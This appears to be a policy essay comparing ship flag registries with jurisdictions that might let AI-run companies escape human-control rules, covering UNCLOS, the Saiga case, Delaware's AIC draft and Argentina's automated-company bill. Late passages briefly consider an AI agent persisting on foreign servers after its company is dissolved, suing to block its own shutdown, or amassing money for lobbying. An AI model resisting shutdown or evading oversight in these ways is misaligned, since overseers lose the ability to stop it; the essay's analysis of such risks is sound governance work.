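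The new flag state takes over the duties in Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). It must control the ship in "administrative, technical and social matters", which includes having it surveyed before registration and investigating serious accidents. It must also ensure that the ship has a qualified master and a large enough crew. This crewing requirement is shipping's nearest equivalent to a human-control rule, and the new flag state decides how large the crew must be.

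Article 94 also obliges flag states to follow generally accepted international safety standards, so much of the safety law is formally the same under every flag. Owners who shop for a flag are mostly looking for lower taxes, cheaper crews and, in the worst cases, weak enforcement. An AI company could gain more from moving. No treaty sets comparably detailed minimum standards for human oversight, so the company might escape the rule itself as well as its enforcement.

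### Why private companies run some registers

A private company, the Liberian International Ship and Corporate Registry (LISCR), runs Liberia's register from the United States. LISCR's *LEG 113 meeting summary* (2026) gives the company's address as Dulles, Virginia. Another private company, International Registries, runs the Marshall Islands' register, also from Virginia.

International law makes the state responsible for its ships but does not specify who must staff the register. The IMO accepts private operators if a formal contract defines their functions and provides for government supervision. Using a private operator brings a small state money without the expense of training surveyors and opening offices in distant ports. Liberia's register has 27 offices worldwide, according to The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026), an industry executive's survey of the business. Classification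 societies carry out much of the technical inspection.

Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, devised the Liberian arrangement in 1948. His company gave the government 25% of the revenue, put 10% into social programmes and kept the rest. The register still matters to the national budget. allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 million dollars in maritime revenue this year.

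The worry is that the company earns more by accepting more ships, while the state is legally responsible for bad ones. The seriousness of this problem depends on how much the company has to lose. LISCR and International Registries have large fleets of paying customers and take part in international rule-making, as LISCR did when it joined the working group on the 2026 registration guidelines. A contractor that starts a register for quick fees has less reason to turn ships away. A state with no technical expertise could offer registration for AI in the same way, by hiring a contractor to supply the whole administration.

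### From Panama to the second registers

The first foreign ship to join Panama's register, in August 1919, was the *Belen Quezada*, which later smuggled alcohol into the United States during Prohibition. Krężel (2023), a maritime lawyer, writes that American owners reflagged their ships after the First World War because of Prohibition and a 1920 shipping law that extended seamen's rights. Passenger lines wanted to serve alcohol on board, and cargo owners wanted cheaper crews. Crews on early Panamanian-flagged ships earned wages on the Japanese scale, well below Western wages. Owners kept reflagging after Prohibition ended in 1933. Liberia registered its first ship in 1949, and less than twenty years later its register had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world.

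The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a federation of unions, began a campaign against flags of convenience in 1948. It wanted ships to fly the flag of the country where their real owners were based. Where that failed, it pressed owners to sign agreements on pay and conditions, and dockworkers sometimes helped by refusing to handle a ship. The campaign won agreements for many crews but did not return the fleets to the flags of their owners' countries.

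Traditional maritime states eventually copied part of what the open registries offered by creating "second registers", which used the national flag or that of a dependency but had looser rules, especially on crewing. The Isle of Man became a second British register in 1984, Norway opened its International Ship Register in 1987, and France and Germany had followed by 1989. Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State* reports that seafarers found little to welcome in these registers because jobs continued to disappear. It adds that the same pressure also led governments to relax crewing and labour rules on their ordinary registers.

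This is fairly good evidence of a race to the bottom, though mainly in labour rules. Norway could let its shipowners hire cheaper foreign crews and still inspect the ships itself. If companies threatened to move an AI system abroad, a government might similarly keep its technical requirements but require fewer human supervisors.

Open registries now hold most of the world's merchant tonnage. *Maritime and other transport*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), gives their size in deadweight tons, a measure of how much ships can carry. The table compares these figures with the world total of 2.53 billion tons that Schuler (2026) reports in *A Growing, Aging Global Fleet Faces a New Era of Shipping Disruption*.

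| Register, 1 January 2026 | Million deadweight tons | Share of world fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | 447 | 17.7% |
| Panama | 350 | 13.8% |
| Marshall Islands | 318 | 12.6% |
| All three | 1,115 | 44.1% |

The ten largest open registries together hold 55% of the global merchant fleet, according to the German shipping institute ISL in *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. The share is above 70% in counts that classify more registries as open.

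Panama has since fallen to third place. Its fleet shrank by 15% in gross tons, a measure of ships' internal volume, between the end of 2025 and September 2026, allAfrica reports. Panama had removed operators linked to a Hong Kong company from two canal ports, and Chinese authorities responded by inspecting Panamanian-flagged ships more closely. Some Chinese leasing companies would finance new vessels only if owners moved ships to another flag. Owners can evidently leave a register within months for reasons unrelated to how well it regulates.

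### The genuine link and why it failed

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets each state set its own conditions for granting its flag, but it also appears to restrict open registries by requiring a "genuine link between the State and the ship". The treaty does not define the link or provide a penalty if it is missing.

In 1956 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts treaties, proposed letting other states refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the ship had no genuine link with its flag state. A 1958 conference kept the requirement for a genuine link but dropped the provision on recognition, and UNCLOS followed the 1958 text.

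That omission decided the leading case, the 1999 judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in *M/V "Saiga" (No. 2)*. In 1997 Guinea arrested the *Saiga*, a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, but a Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish company managed it and its crew were Ukrainian. Guinea argued that Saint Vincent could not control a ship whose owner and operator were outside its jurisdiction. Guinea said that, without a genuine link, it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality or answer Saint Vincent's claim.

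The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the genuine link requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and gives other states no grounds for challenging a registration. A state that suspects poor control may report the facts to the flag state, which must investigate and, "if appropriate", act. The tribunal also found that Guinea had not proved the link was missing. Saint Vincent had pointed to a local company that represented the owner, yearly surveys by classification societies and a legal preference for Vincentian crew. The tribunal did not say whether these would have been enough to show a genuine link.

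Some legal scholars read the *Saiga* judgment more narrowly. They accept that other states cannot declare a registration invalid, but argue that a flag state which plainly refuses to control its ships should lose its exclusive authority over them. Some older practice supports this. In 1826 Britain authorised its navy to seize armed Greek ships because the Greek authorities could not restrain them. The argument is reasonable, but a state that acted on it after *Saiga* would take a considerable legal risk.

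In 1986 the United Nations tried to specify what the link required in a Convention on Conditions for Registration of Ships. The convention would have required the people responsible for a ship to be "readily identifiable and accountable", and a flag state's nationals to take part in either owning or crewing its ships. It could enter into force only once 40 states with a quarter of the world's tonnage had joined. By March 2020 only fifteen had, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, and it is still not in force. Open registries had little reason to support a limit on their own business, although Liberia did join. The traditional maritime states were by then opening second registers, and many therefore also wanted freedom to use foreign crews.

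Calls to define the "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state have continued. The environmental group WWF and the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) asked governments to negotiate a new agreement under UNCLOS setting requirements for the link. IMO has instead concentrated on making flag states perform their duties. There is a good argument for this approach, because local ownership is a poor guide to how well a state supervises its ships. The Marshall Islands, for example, has almost no domestic shipowners but a respected register.

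A law that required an AI company to have a "real connection" with its country of registration would probably fail in the same way. The company could rent an office, appoint a local agent and pay for a yearly audit, which is roughly the evidence Saint Vincent offered. To make the connection matter, the law should specify what proves it, such as staff in the country with the power and training to stop the system. It should also allow authorities elsewhere to check that this proof is real and refuse to honour the registration if it is not. A simpler option is to apply the law regardless of where a company is registered, as the EU AI Act does.

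### Lost and detained ships

The best early evidence comes from Li and Wonham's *Who is safe and who is at risk* (1999), which covers 20 years of ships sunk or damaged beyond repair in 36 of the world's main fleets. They compared large and small registers by total loss rate, the share of a fleet lost to accidents over a given period. They found that open-registry ships tended to be substandard, but that some open registries had quite acceptable records. Developing maritime countries as a group did better than developed ones, some of which were worse than the world average.

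*The safety and quality of open registers* (Li, 1999), a companion study, also examined detentions, in which port inspectors hold a ship until its owner corrects serious faults. Open registries other than Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Barbados had above-average rates of both losses and detentions. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, two of the three largest open registries today, were thus already doing better than most others in the 1990s.

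Casualty records for 1997 to 1999 from Lloyd's, the shipping information service, also show that flags of convenience had a worse record than either national flags or second registers. Results varied widely among flags of convenience, and the newer, faster-growing registers were the most likely to do badly. Second registers also let owners hire cheaper foreign crews, so if cheap crews alone caused the accidents, second registers should have done about as badly.

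All three sets of results are more than 25 years old, and the largest registers now do well on most measures. The International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, scores flag states on 19 indicators, including port inspection results and treaty ratifications. The five largest open registers (the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama) each had at most one negative mark, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). Inspection results are better evidence, because the association's members use these flags and a state can ratify a treaty without enforcing it.

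The Bahamas had one ship detained in 591 US inspections in 2025, The Maritime Executive reports. The Marshall Islands has qualified for the US Coast Guard's programme for high-quality foreign flags for 22 years in a row. The Cayman Islands, which has just 0.27% of world tonnage, has the best rating from the Paris Memorandum, a group of mainly European port authorities that ranks flags by inspection results. Panama's record is more mixed. Lloyd's List reported that it was on the Paris group's middle "grey" list in 2025 but on the "white" list of the equivalent Asia-Pacific group. It was back on the Paris white list by mid-2026.

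By contrast, some small registers grew suddenly. The Cook Islands' fleet expanded by about 140% in 2024, partly because tankers evading oil sanctions joined it. The register later deleted dozens of these tankers. The state had expected to earn only about 66,000 New Zealand dollars a year from the whole register, which would not pay for much supervision. The warning sign in both the 1990s figures and the Cook Islands case is rapid growth in a register with little capacity to check who is joining. Small size alone is not the problem, since the Cayman register is also small.

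### Pay and conditions on board

There is much less evidence on working conditions by flag than on lost ships, which are easy to count. Unpaid wages and exhausted crews mostly come to light when somebody complains or an inspector asks. IMO and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, keep a joint database of crews whose employers have abandoned them, but it records only the extreme cases.

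SIRC, a seafarers' research centre at Cardiff University, tried to fill part of this gap with its Flag State Audit of 2003. Nik Winchester and Tony Alderton scored each flag state's capacity to regulate, giving labour matters the same weight as technical and administrative ones. Winchester concluded that states sell flags in a market where strong regulation deters shipowners, so they tend to put profit first. The audit measured whether states had the means to protect crews, not how crews lived. Winchester's conclusion fits the small, fast-growing registers better than Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which attract owners while keeping good inspection records.

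The clearest effect of open registries was that owners could hire seafarers from poorer countries, and those from richer countries lost work. In 2010 the head of IMO credited open registries with this change, noting that developing and newly industrialised countries supplied most of the world's seafarers. A sailor from Manila might earn far less than the Norwegian he replaced but far more than he could at home. Whether that counts as harm depends partly on whose position one considers, but the unions were right that changing a ship's flag weakened the protections rich countries had given their own crews.

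Pay and conditions depend less on the flag than they once did. The ILO's Maritime Labour Convention, in force since 2013, sets minimum standards for hours of rest, food, accommodation and getting crews home, and port inspectors can check whether foreign ships meet them. Second registers have also made low-wage foreign crews common under European flags.

Labour conditions on ships are a closer comparison for a human-control rule than shipwrecks are. A ship can carry the number of officers its papers require while the one on watch is too tired to react. Similarly, an AI company can employ the required overseer but give that person more alerts than anyone could read. Neither failure appears in a register, and often no accident reveals it.

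### What explains the good and bad registers

Ship age accounts for some of the difference. Li found that loss rates, detention rates and ship age were highly correlated. The average Liberian ship is now 12.6 years old and the average Panamanian ship 19.5, which is consistent with their inspection records. But old ships would be lost more often under any flag. To illustrate with invented figures, if 1 in 1,000 newer ships and 5 in 1,000 older ones sank each year, a register with 90% newer ships would lose 1.4 per 1,000 and one with 10% would lose 4.6, more than three times as many, even if both supervised their ships equally well.

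A fair test of a flag's effect would compare ships of the same age, type and size in similar waters. One review of casualty statistics found that poor flag states were still associated with accidents, but age, ship type, size, area and sea conditions also contributed strongly. The flag probably affects safety, but less than raw loss rates suggest.

Registers also have some control over the age of their ships. In 2025 Panama stopped accepting tankers and bulk carriers more than 15 years old, to distance itself from ships carrying sanctioned oil. Its record may improve as a result, but the ships it refuses may go to a less careful register. World tonnage figures would barely reflect that move. Schuler reports that 42% of merchant ships are over 20 years old but make up only 17.4% of carrying capacity, so a register can hold many of the riskiest ships and still look unimportant by tonnage.

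Good and bad owners also tend to choose different registries. An owner with a new ship, a bank loan and a contract with a large oil company wants a flag that will not cause delays. Liberia has drawn 28% of newly built tonnage in the past two years. An owner who plans to run an old tanker until it fails wants a registry that makes few checks. The apparent effects of good or bad regulation therefore come partly from owners' choices, and a strict registry could improve its own figures without making shipping as a whole any safer.

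Reputation gives an established register a reason to be strict. If port inspectors lower its flag's rating, all its customers may face more inspections and delays, even those with excellent ships. A new register has few good customers to lose. This would explain why newer registers did worse in the 1990s, but it does not explain the Marshall Islands, which opened its register to foreign ships only around 1990 and was already one of Li's exceptions by 1999. Its operator, International Registries, had grown out of the company that ran Liberia's register, so it already had experience and a reputation among shipowners. The operator's record may matter more than the register's age.

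A register's reputation affects behaviour only when outsiders act on it. Port authorities can detain ships, and insurers, banks and charterers can refuse to deal with a badly rated flag. The political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre's central argument in *Flagging Standards* (2006) was that open registries raised their standards where others could exclude their ships from something valuable, and that this produced a middling level of regulation. Samuel Barrows, writing on shipping safety in 2009, was more optimistic and saw a late race to the top, which he also linked to port inspections.

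Panama's recent behaviour fits this explanation. After the Paris group downgraded Panama, the country tightened its checks on new ships and began targeting high-risk vessels before they reached European ports. China's campaign against Panamanian ships showed how much power port states have, and that they can use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

AI companies would probably also sort themselves by age and owner quality, with well-funded developers choosing respectable jurisdictions and the rest going elsewhere. The outside pressure on ship registries is harder to reproduce. Port authorities can rank flags because they inspect thousands of ships a year and record what they find, and a detained ship costs its owner money every day. No comparable count exists of AI systems whose human overseers were absent, untrained or ignored, so a careless AI register would risk little damage to its reputation.

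## Judging a law that lets an AI system run or own a company

A state would need to create a legal form for AI-run companies before it could sell registrations to them, as Panama and Liberia do to shipowners. In 2026 Delaware and Argentina each drafted a proposal for such a form, under which an AI system rather than a human manager would legally make the company's decisions. If either proposal became law, owners could try to use the new form to avoid human-control rules.

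### What legal personality does

Legal personality is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. People, companies, universities and cities all have it. If a delivery company's van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company and collect from its bank account without working out which shareholder to blame. Most company forms add limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they put in but do not have to pay the company's debts. A law can grant personality without limited liability. In most American states, for example, a general partnership is a legal entity, but its partners are still personally liable for its debts.

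Putting an AI system in a company usually creates a new owner and a new defendant but leaves existing rules on conduct in place. A company needs a licence to sell medicines just as a person does, and the AI Act's duty to assign a human overseer applies whoever manages the company.

The exception is a rule that applies to people only through their position in a company. Suppose a statute requires "the manager" of a lending company to review every refused loan. If the manager is software, the software can do the review, and the company can comply with the statute without any human control. The Delaware draft makes this a practical concern, because its definition of "person" includes an AI agent wherever the word refers to the manager. A drafter can avoid the problem by placing the duty on the company and requiring it to assign the task to a natural person. British company law deals with part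 of the problem by requiring every company to have at least one human director.

### What a company takes with it to another country

European courts have worked out in some detail which of its home country's rules a company can rely on when it operates abroad. In the leading case, a Danish couple registered a company called Centros in England to avoid Denmark's minimum capital of 200,000 kroner. Centros never traded in Britain, and Denmark refused to register its Danish branch. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice held that the refusal breached freedom of establishment, the right of a company formed in one member state to operate in another. It ruled this way even though the couple had openly shopped for a jurisdiction. But the Court also noted that the Danish rules at issue governed how companies are formed, not how particular trades are carried on, and it left Denmark free to act against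 fraud.

Later rulings were broadly similar. In *Überseering* (2002), Germany had to let a Dutch company sue in its courts even though Germany considered the company's headquarters to have moved there. In *Inspire Art* (2003), the Netherlands could not impose its capital rules on an English company that did business only in the Netherlands. In *Kornhaas* (2015), however, Germany could use its insolvency law to make the director of an English company repay money that the company had paid out after becoming insolvent.

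These judgments protect companies formed in a member state, so a Delaware or Argentine company could not rely on them, although some treaties and national laws provide similar recognition. The problem would be harder if an EU country allowed an AI system to run a company. Other member states would probably have to recognise the company, but they could still apply the AI Act and their own safety laws to its activities.

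American states follow the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state where a company is incorporated governs relations among the company, its managers and its owners. That law also usually decides whether the owners are liable for the company's debts. Other states' laws govern what the company does on their territory. A Delaware company that runs driverless taxis in San Francisco needs California's permit, whether a person or a program manages it.

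An owner can therefore carry a liability shield into another jurisdiction much more easily than an exemption from a conduct rule. If an AI-run company formed in Delaware injured somebody in Texas, the victim could probably sue in Texas under Texas law and win. Delaware law would then determine whether the owner had to pay what the company could not.

### Earlier ways to put software in charge

Owners may not need a new law to let software run a company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing statutes already permit a limited liability company (LLC) with no members. A person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraws. Many states dissolve an LLC once it has had no members for a set period, often 90 days, so Bayern suggested ways around this, such as two LLCs that own each other. Matthew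 Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, replied that courts would not read the statutes so literally. An owner who wants software to run a business can avoid this dispute by staying on as a passive member.

Some jurisdictions have also passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members typically vote with digital tokens and whose rules run as programs on a blockchain. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, provided that somebody can update those programs. The Marshall Islands followed in 2022, and a private company handles the registrations, as with its ship register. These laws give token holders a legal entity but do not make a program a legal person, and people still make the main decisions in most DAOs.

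In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to study giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make the robots themselves responsible for damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers might use the status to avoid liability. The Commission never proposed the status, and by 2020 the Parliament had decided that AI systems should not have legal personality.

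Several American states have banned AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. These laws probably would not stop an AI system from running a Delaware company, because the legal person is the company, not the software managing it. To prevent that, a law would have to bar AI systems from being managers or directors, as a 2025 Ohio bill proposed.

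### Delaware's draft

Delaware is the legal home of most large American companies and earns a large part of its budget from company taxes and fees. The 2 June text of a bill in its House of Representatives, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new legal form, the artificial intelligence company (AIC), and a regulatory sandbox in which to test it. A state committee on business uses of AI proposed the form, according to *Alternative Entities* (2026), a post on a corporate lawyers' blog.

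An existing Delaware company would apply to a committee that the Secretary of State chairs. The company would describe its plan, the risks and how it would end the test, and list every state rule it wants to be exempt from. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide. If the committee approved, the company would form an AIC, become its only member (its owner) and appoint an AI agent as manager. The draft defines an agent as software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close after 30 months, and the Act would expire 36 months after enactment.

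Only entities can apply, and the draft doesn't count individuals as entities, so every AIC in the sandbox would belong to another company. The draft includes a human contact for the committee and a human "member representative" who acts for the owner, but neither has a duty to watch the AI agent. An AIC may test its product only on other entities, not on consumers, though it could still injure a bystander.

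Unlike Delaware's ordinary LLC law, the draft sets a minimum capital requirement. An AIC's assets must exceed its liabilities by an amount that the Secretary of State will set, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or something close to cash. The owner must make up any shortfall, and a creditor can enforce this duty.

In return, the AIC is responsible for its own debts. Courts sometimes make an owner pay a company's debts because the company was merely the owner's instrument or agent, and the draft blocks those arguments while the AIC has adequate capital. Adequate capital does not protect an owner who uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who lets it act outside its stated purpose when the owner knew or should have known it was doing so. Owners remain liable for their own conduct under other law.

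The capital duty and the liability shield are hard to reconcile. Suppose an AIC with 1 million dollars causes 10 million dollars of harm. Its liabilities now exceed its assets, so the owner must contribute more, and the victim, as a creditor, may enforce that duty. Read literally, the duty removes most of the owner's protection. Yet the draft also says that membership alone does not make the owner liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". The legislature should resolve this before a court has to, because the answer determines who pays after a serious accident.

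For human-control rules, the exemptions matter more than the new company form. An applicant may ask for an exemption from any state statute, regulation or licensing requirement, but the committee cannot grant it if the agency that enforces the rule refuses. Criminal law, consumer protection law and civil damages continue to apply. But if Delaware requires a licensed person to approve a certain kind of transaction, the committee could waive that requirement for two years with the agency's consent. The literal wording exempts the owner but not the AIC, presumably because of a drafting error. Delaware cannot waive federal law or the rules of California or the EU.

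Outsiders might find it hard to learn what the committee had waived. The records that companies submit would not be public, and committee members would have to keep them confidential, though the state could share them with other regulators, including foreign ones. The committee would have to publish a final report after the last test, but interim reports would be optional, and it would not have to publish each exemption. The draft therefore allows little of the outside scrutiny that improved some ship registers.

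A short clause near the end of the sandbox chapter lets the committee make agreements with other states and foreign regulators, under which each side could admit companies that the other had authorised. If Delaware signed one with a country that hardly checks applicants, a company could get authorised there and then enter Delaware's sandbox. A safer clause would limit such agreements to places with equivalent capital, shutdown and reporting requirements.

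The draft had no sponsor or bill number in June. Delaware's legislature normally sits from January to June, so the draft would most likely have to start the legislative process in 2027.

### Argentina's company-law bill

President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a broader bill on 29 May 2026 to replace much of the 1972 company law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, the bill would introduce automated companies, which would do business through AI agents or other algorithms and would need no employees. They would have to include the word "Automated" in their names. The bill would also create a type of company for DAOs.

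*Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that human shareholders would be optional under Argentina's bill. But even the bill's most autonomous form, the DAO, requires a human legal representative for acts that need a person's signature. It also requires a human promoter, who signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

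The promoter's unlimited liability to outsiders for those obligations ends once the DAO has properly registered. From then on, the company pays for any harm, including harm its software causes, from its own assets. Its administrators must be human, but they are liable only for their own wrongdoing, such as abusing their powers or breaking the law. If the software injures somebody and no administrator has done anything wrong, the victim can collect only from the company's assets.

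Two other provisions would make Argentina attractive to foreign owners. A company could choose foreign law and arbitration for its internal disputes in its bylaws. Public registries could not add restrictions or conditions to what the law permits, according to Marval. A registry that noticed many empty AI-run companies would therefore have to wait for Congress to act, whereas Panama's ship register could tighten its own admission rules.

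Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He argued that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The objections concerned liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

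A week later, on 19 August, the government dropped its proposal for companies with no human participation and accepted that a responsible person would be mandatory, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). Daniel Bensusán, the committee's vice-president, had objected that nobody would answer for harm, according to La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026).

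The concession may be weaker than the headlines suggested. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, spoke of responsible "physical" persons. But according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), she also said the administrative body would need at least one legal person with the competence to control the automated systems. In law, a "legal person" can be another company. If the final wording allows that, an owner could fill the post with a shell company, leaving a victim to pursue one company without assets after another. Requiring a natural person would close this gap, though that person would also need the authority and technical means to stop the system.

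In late September the proposal was still a bill. Experts told the news agency EFE that it would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity", according to ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026). Congress has a separate bill on automated companies and DAOs, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina's *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*. It would provide registration within 24 hours, but it also includes rules on holding humans responsible, identifying real owners and protecting third parties.

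### Does a separate company make AI easier to hold to account?

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) support the Delaware draft. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, they argue that giving an autonomous system a legal identity makes it visible and open to lawsuits. Software can already make contracts and pay suppliers, they write, and if the United States offers no legal form that makes it accountable, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure. Both have a stake in the project. John Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the public-private partnership behind it, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Delaware Secretary of State, who would chair the committee.

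The draft does include rules that would help a claimant. The AI manager must record every action it takes. The AIC is presumed to know whatever its agent knows or could work out, and the agent is presumed to intend the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Those presumptions would help a victim whose claim depends on knowledge or intent, which are hard to prove about software. None of these rules applies when an owner runs an AI agent through an ordinary LLC.

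Most AI agents are already run by someone a victim can sue. If a bank uses an agent to approve loans, the bank is the defendant, and all its assets are available to pay damages. Moving the agent into an AIC gives the victim a new defendant with less money and may shield the bank from the suit. The new form adds accountability mainly where an agent has no identifiable owner, but people who prefer anonymity are unlikely to apply to a committee, deposit capital and open their records to audit. The warning about offshore migration has the same weakness, since an operator who wants to hide can do so whether or not Delaware passes the law.

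The law professor Lynn LoPucki made the most thorough case against such companies in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). LoPucki expected them to do best in crime, where it helps to have no human to arrest. Governments often cannot tell who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration quickly. States also compete for registration fees, so LoPucki doubted that any single government could stop algorithms from controlling companies. Like Nussbaum's comparison with offshore finance, LoPucki's argument is more persuasive about how owners stay hidden than about how companies escape conduct rules.

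The historian Yuval Noah Harari worries that an AI system with a company of its own could accumulate money and spend it on lobbying. Delaware's draft limits this for now, since the owner can take out the profits and dissolve the company at any time. Under the Argentine plan, as Stanciuc describes it, a company could have no human shareholders, so nobody would have a personal interest in taking out its profits or dissolving it.

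Companies have no right to keep existing, and courts dissolve them regularly, but some of the fear about loss of control assumes that a legal person has such a right. The Delaware draft grants legal personality but requires the applicant to swear that it can technically terminate the agent, and it lets the state suspend the test and order the company dissolved. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction". Under the draft, however, only the owner may bring a case in the company's name, so an AI manager could not go to court to prevent its own shutdown.

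Dissolving a company does not stop its software, and a copy of the agent could keep running on a rented server abroad. The sworn statement is therefore more important than the power to dissolve. Delaware should test the off-switch before admitting an applicant, since the application form requires only a description of the emergency measures.

### Splitting one business into many companies

Limited liability creates a further problem when companies cost almost nothing to form. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, analyses it in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). An owner can divide an activity among many AI-run companies, each with little capital. Rules that set capital for each company then no longer work, and the owner keeps most of the protection from liability even if each company holds a few units of the activity.

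In this invented example, an owner runs 100 AI agents with 20 million in total capital. On average, one agent causes an accident each year, and each accident does 5 million in damage. A safety measure that costs 1 million a year would halve the number of accidents.

| How the owner arranges the agents | Capital of the company that has the accident | Unpaid part of the 5 million | What the owner saves a year by halving accidents |
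|---|---|---|---|
| One company with 100 agents | 20 million | Nothing | 2.5 million |
| 20 companies with 5 agents each | 1 million | 4 million | 0.5 million |
| 100 companies with 1 agent each | 200,000 | 4.8 million | 0.1 million |

The safety measure always prevents 2.5 million of damage a year, so it is worth its cost to society, but it is worth it to the owner only in the first row. Splitting the business leaves the total capital unchanged, but victims then bear most of the loss and the owner has no financial reason to prevent it. A flat minimum of 1 million per company would make the last arrangement more expensive, since the owner would need 100 million, but it would still leave 4 million of each loss unpaid.

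Zucca's second point concerns agents that share a model, where one defect could cause an accident at all 100 agents at once. The damage would be 500 million, and the owner's 20 million would cover 4% of it however many companies there are. The model's developer is best placed to prevent this but bears only a small part of the harm under current liability rules. Ordinary solvency rules don't help much either. Insurers in some countries must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of years, or all but one in 200. A company could meet that standard while holding no capital for a shared failure that it expects once in 500 years.

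Zucca proposes adding up liability across companies under common control and making developers liable for defects in their models, backed by capital to cover that liability. The Delaware draft does neither, but it does slow an owner who wants to split a business among several AICs, because every test needs its own application and one AIC may not own another. Those limits depend on the committee. If Delaware later made the AIC permanent and let anyone form one by filing a certificate, an owner could form hundreds for 1,000 dollars a year each in tax, plus whatever capital the Secretary of State required.

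### A checklist for reading such a law

A lawmaker considering such a proposal, or a regulator dealing with a company formed under such a law, can first ask whom an authority could order to stop the system. A good answer is a natural person who has the technical means to stop it and is in a place where a court can enforce the order. A registered agent who only forwards letters is not enough.

The next test is who pays when a loss exceeds the stated minimum capital: whether the owner must add more, whether sister companies must contribute, and whether the model's developer is liable. These rules are more informative than the minimum itself. Compulsory insurance could cover part of the excess, but neither proposal clearly requires it.

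Finally, the reader should separate provisions that remove a duty from those that only add a party that can be sued. A new company form by itself only adds such a party, as long as no existing duty depends on the word "manager" or "director". Exemptions from other laws remove duties, and a lawmaker should judge each one as if it were a separate bill. The table applies these tests to both proposals.

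| Test | Delaware draft, June 2026 | Argentine bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom can an authority order to stop the system? | The owner, always another company in the sandbox, which must swear that it can terminate the agent | In a DAO, the human administrators; in an automated company, a responsible person under the August change, possibly another company |
| Who pays if the company cannot? | The owner, in cases of fraud, wilful violation or activity outside the stated purpose; unclear whether the duty to add capital goes further | For a DAO, the promoter before registration, then administrators for their own wrongdoing |
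| Does it remove a duty? | Yes, any state rule that the committee waives with the agency's consent | It removes company-law requirements and limits registries' powers; Marval's summary lists no waiver of safety rules |
| Does it add a defendant? | Yes, with minimum capital and presumptions that help claimants | Yes, but perhaps one with few assets |

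## How port-state control inspects ships whatever their flag

Port-state control is the inspection of foreign ships by the country whose port they enter, with power to detain them. Because jurisdiction depends on the port, an owner cannot avoid an inspection by changing flag. A country can therefore inspect a ship registered in the Comoros when it arrives, even though it cannot stop the Comoros from registering foreign ships and, since the *Saiga* judgment, has had little hope of challenging a registration once granted.

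### Why a port may do what the open sea does not allow

On the high seas, the flag state has almost exclusive jurisdiction over a ship. In another country's coastal waters, the ship has a right of innocent passage, so it may sail through if it does no harm. A ship that voluntarily enters a port has neither protection. The port is part of the port state's internal waters, where that state has much the same authority as on land, and the ship accepts that authority by entering. The port state may also set conditions for entry and turn away ships that do not meet them, although by custom it makes exceptions for ships in distress.

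Port inspectors accept a ship's nationality and check whether the ship meets international standards. By custom, they leave most matters of discipline on board to the flag state.

European maritime authorities first agreed to coordinate such inspections in a memorandum on working conditions aboard ships, signed in The Hague on 2 March 1978. Two weeks later the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-flagged tanker, lost its steering and ran aground off Brittany, spilling more than 200,000 tonnes of crude oil. Governments then wanted inspectors to check safety and pollution controls too. Fourteen authorities signed the broader Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) in January 1982, and it took effect that July. It now has 27 members, including Canada and Russia, whose membership is suspended, according to Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*.

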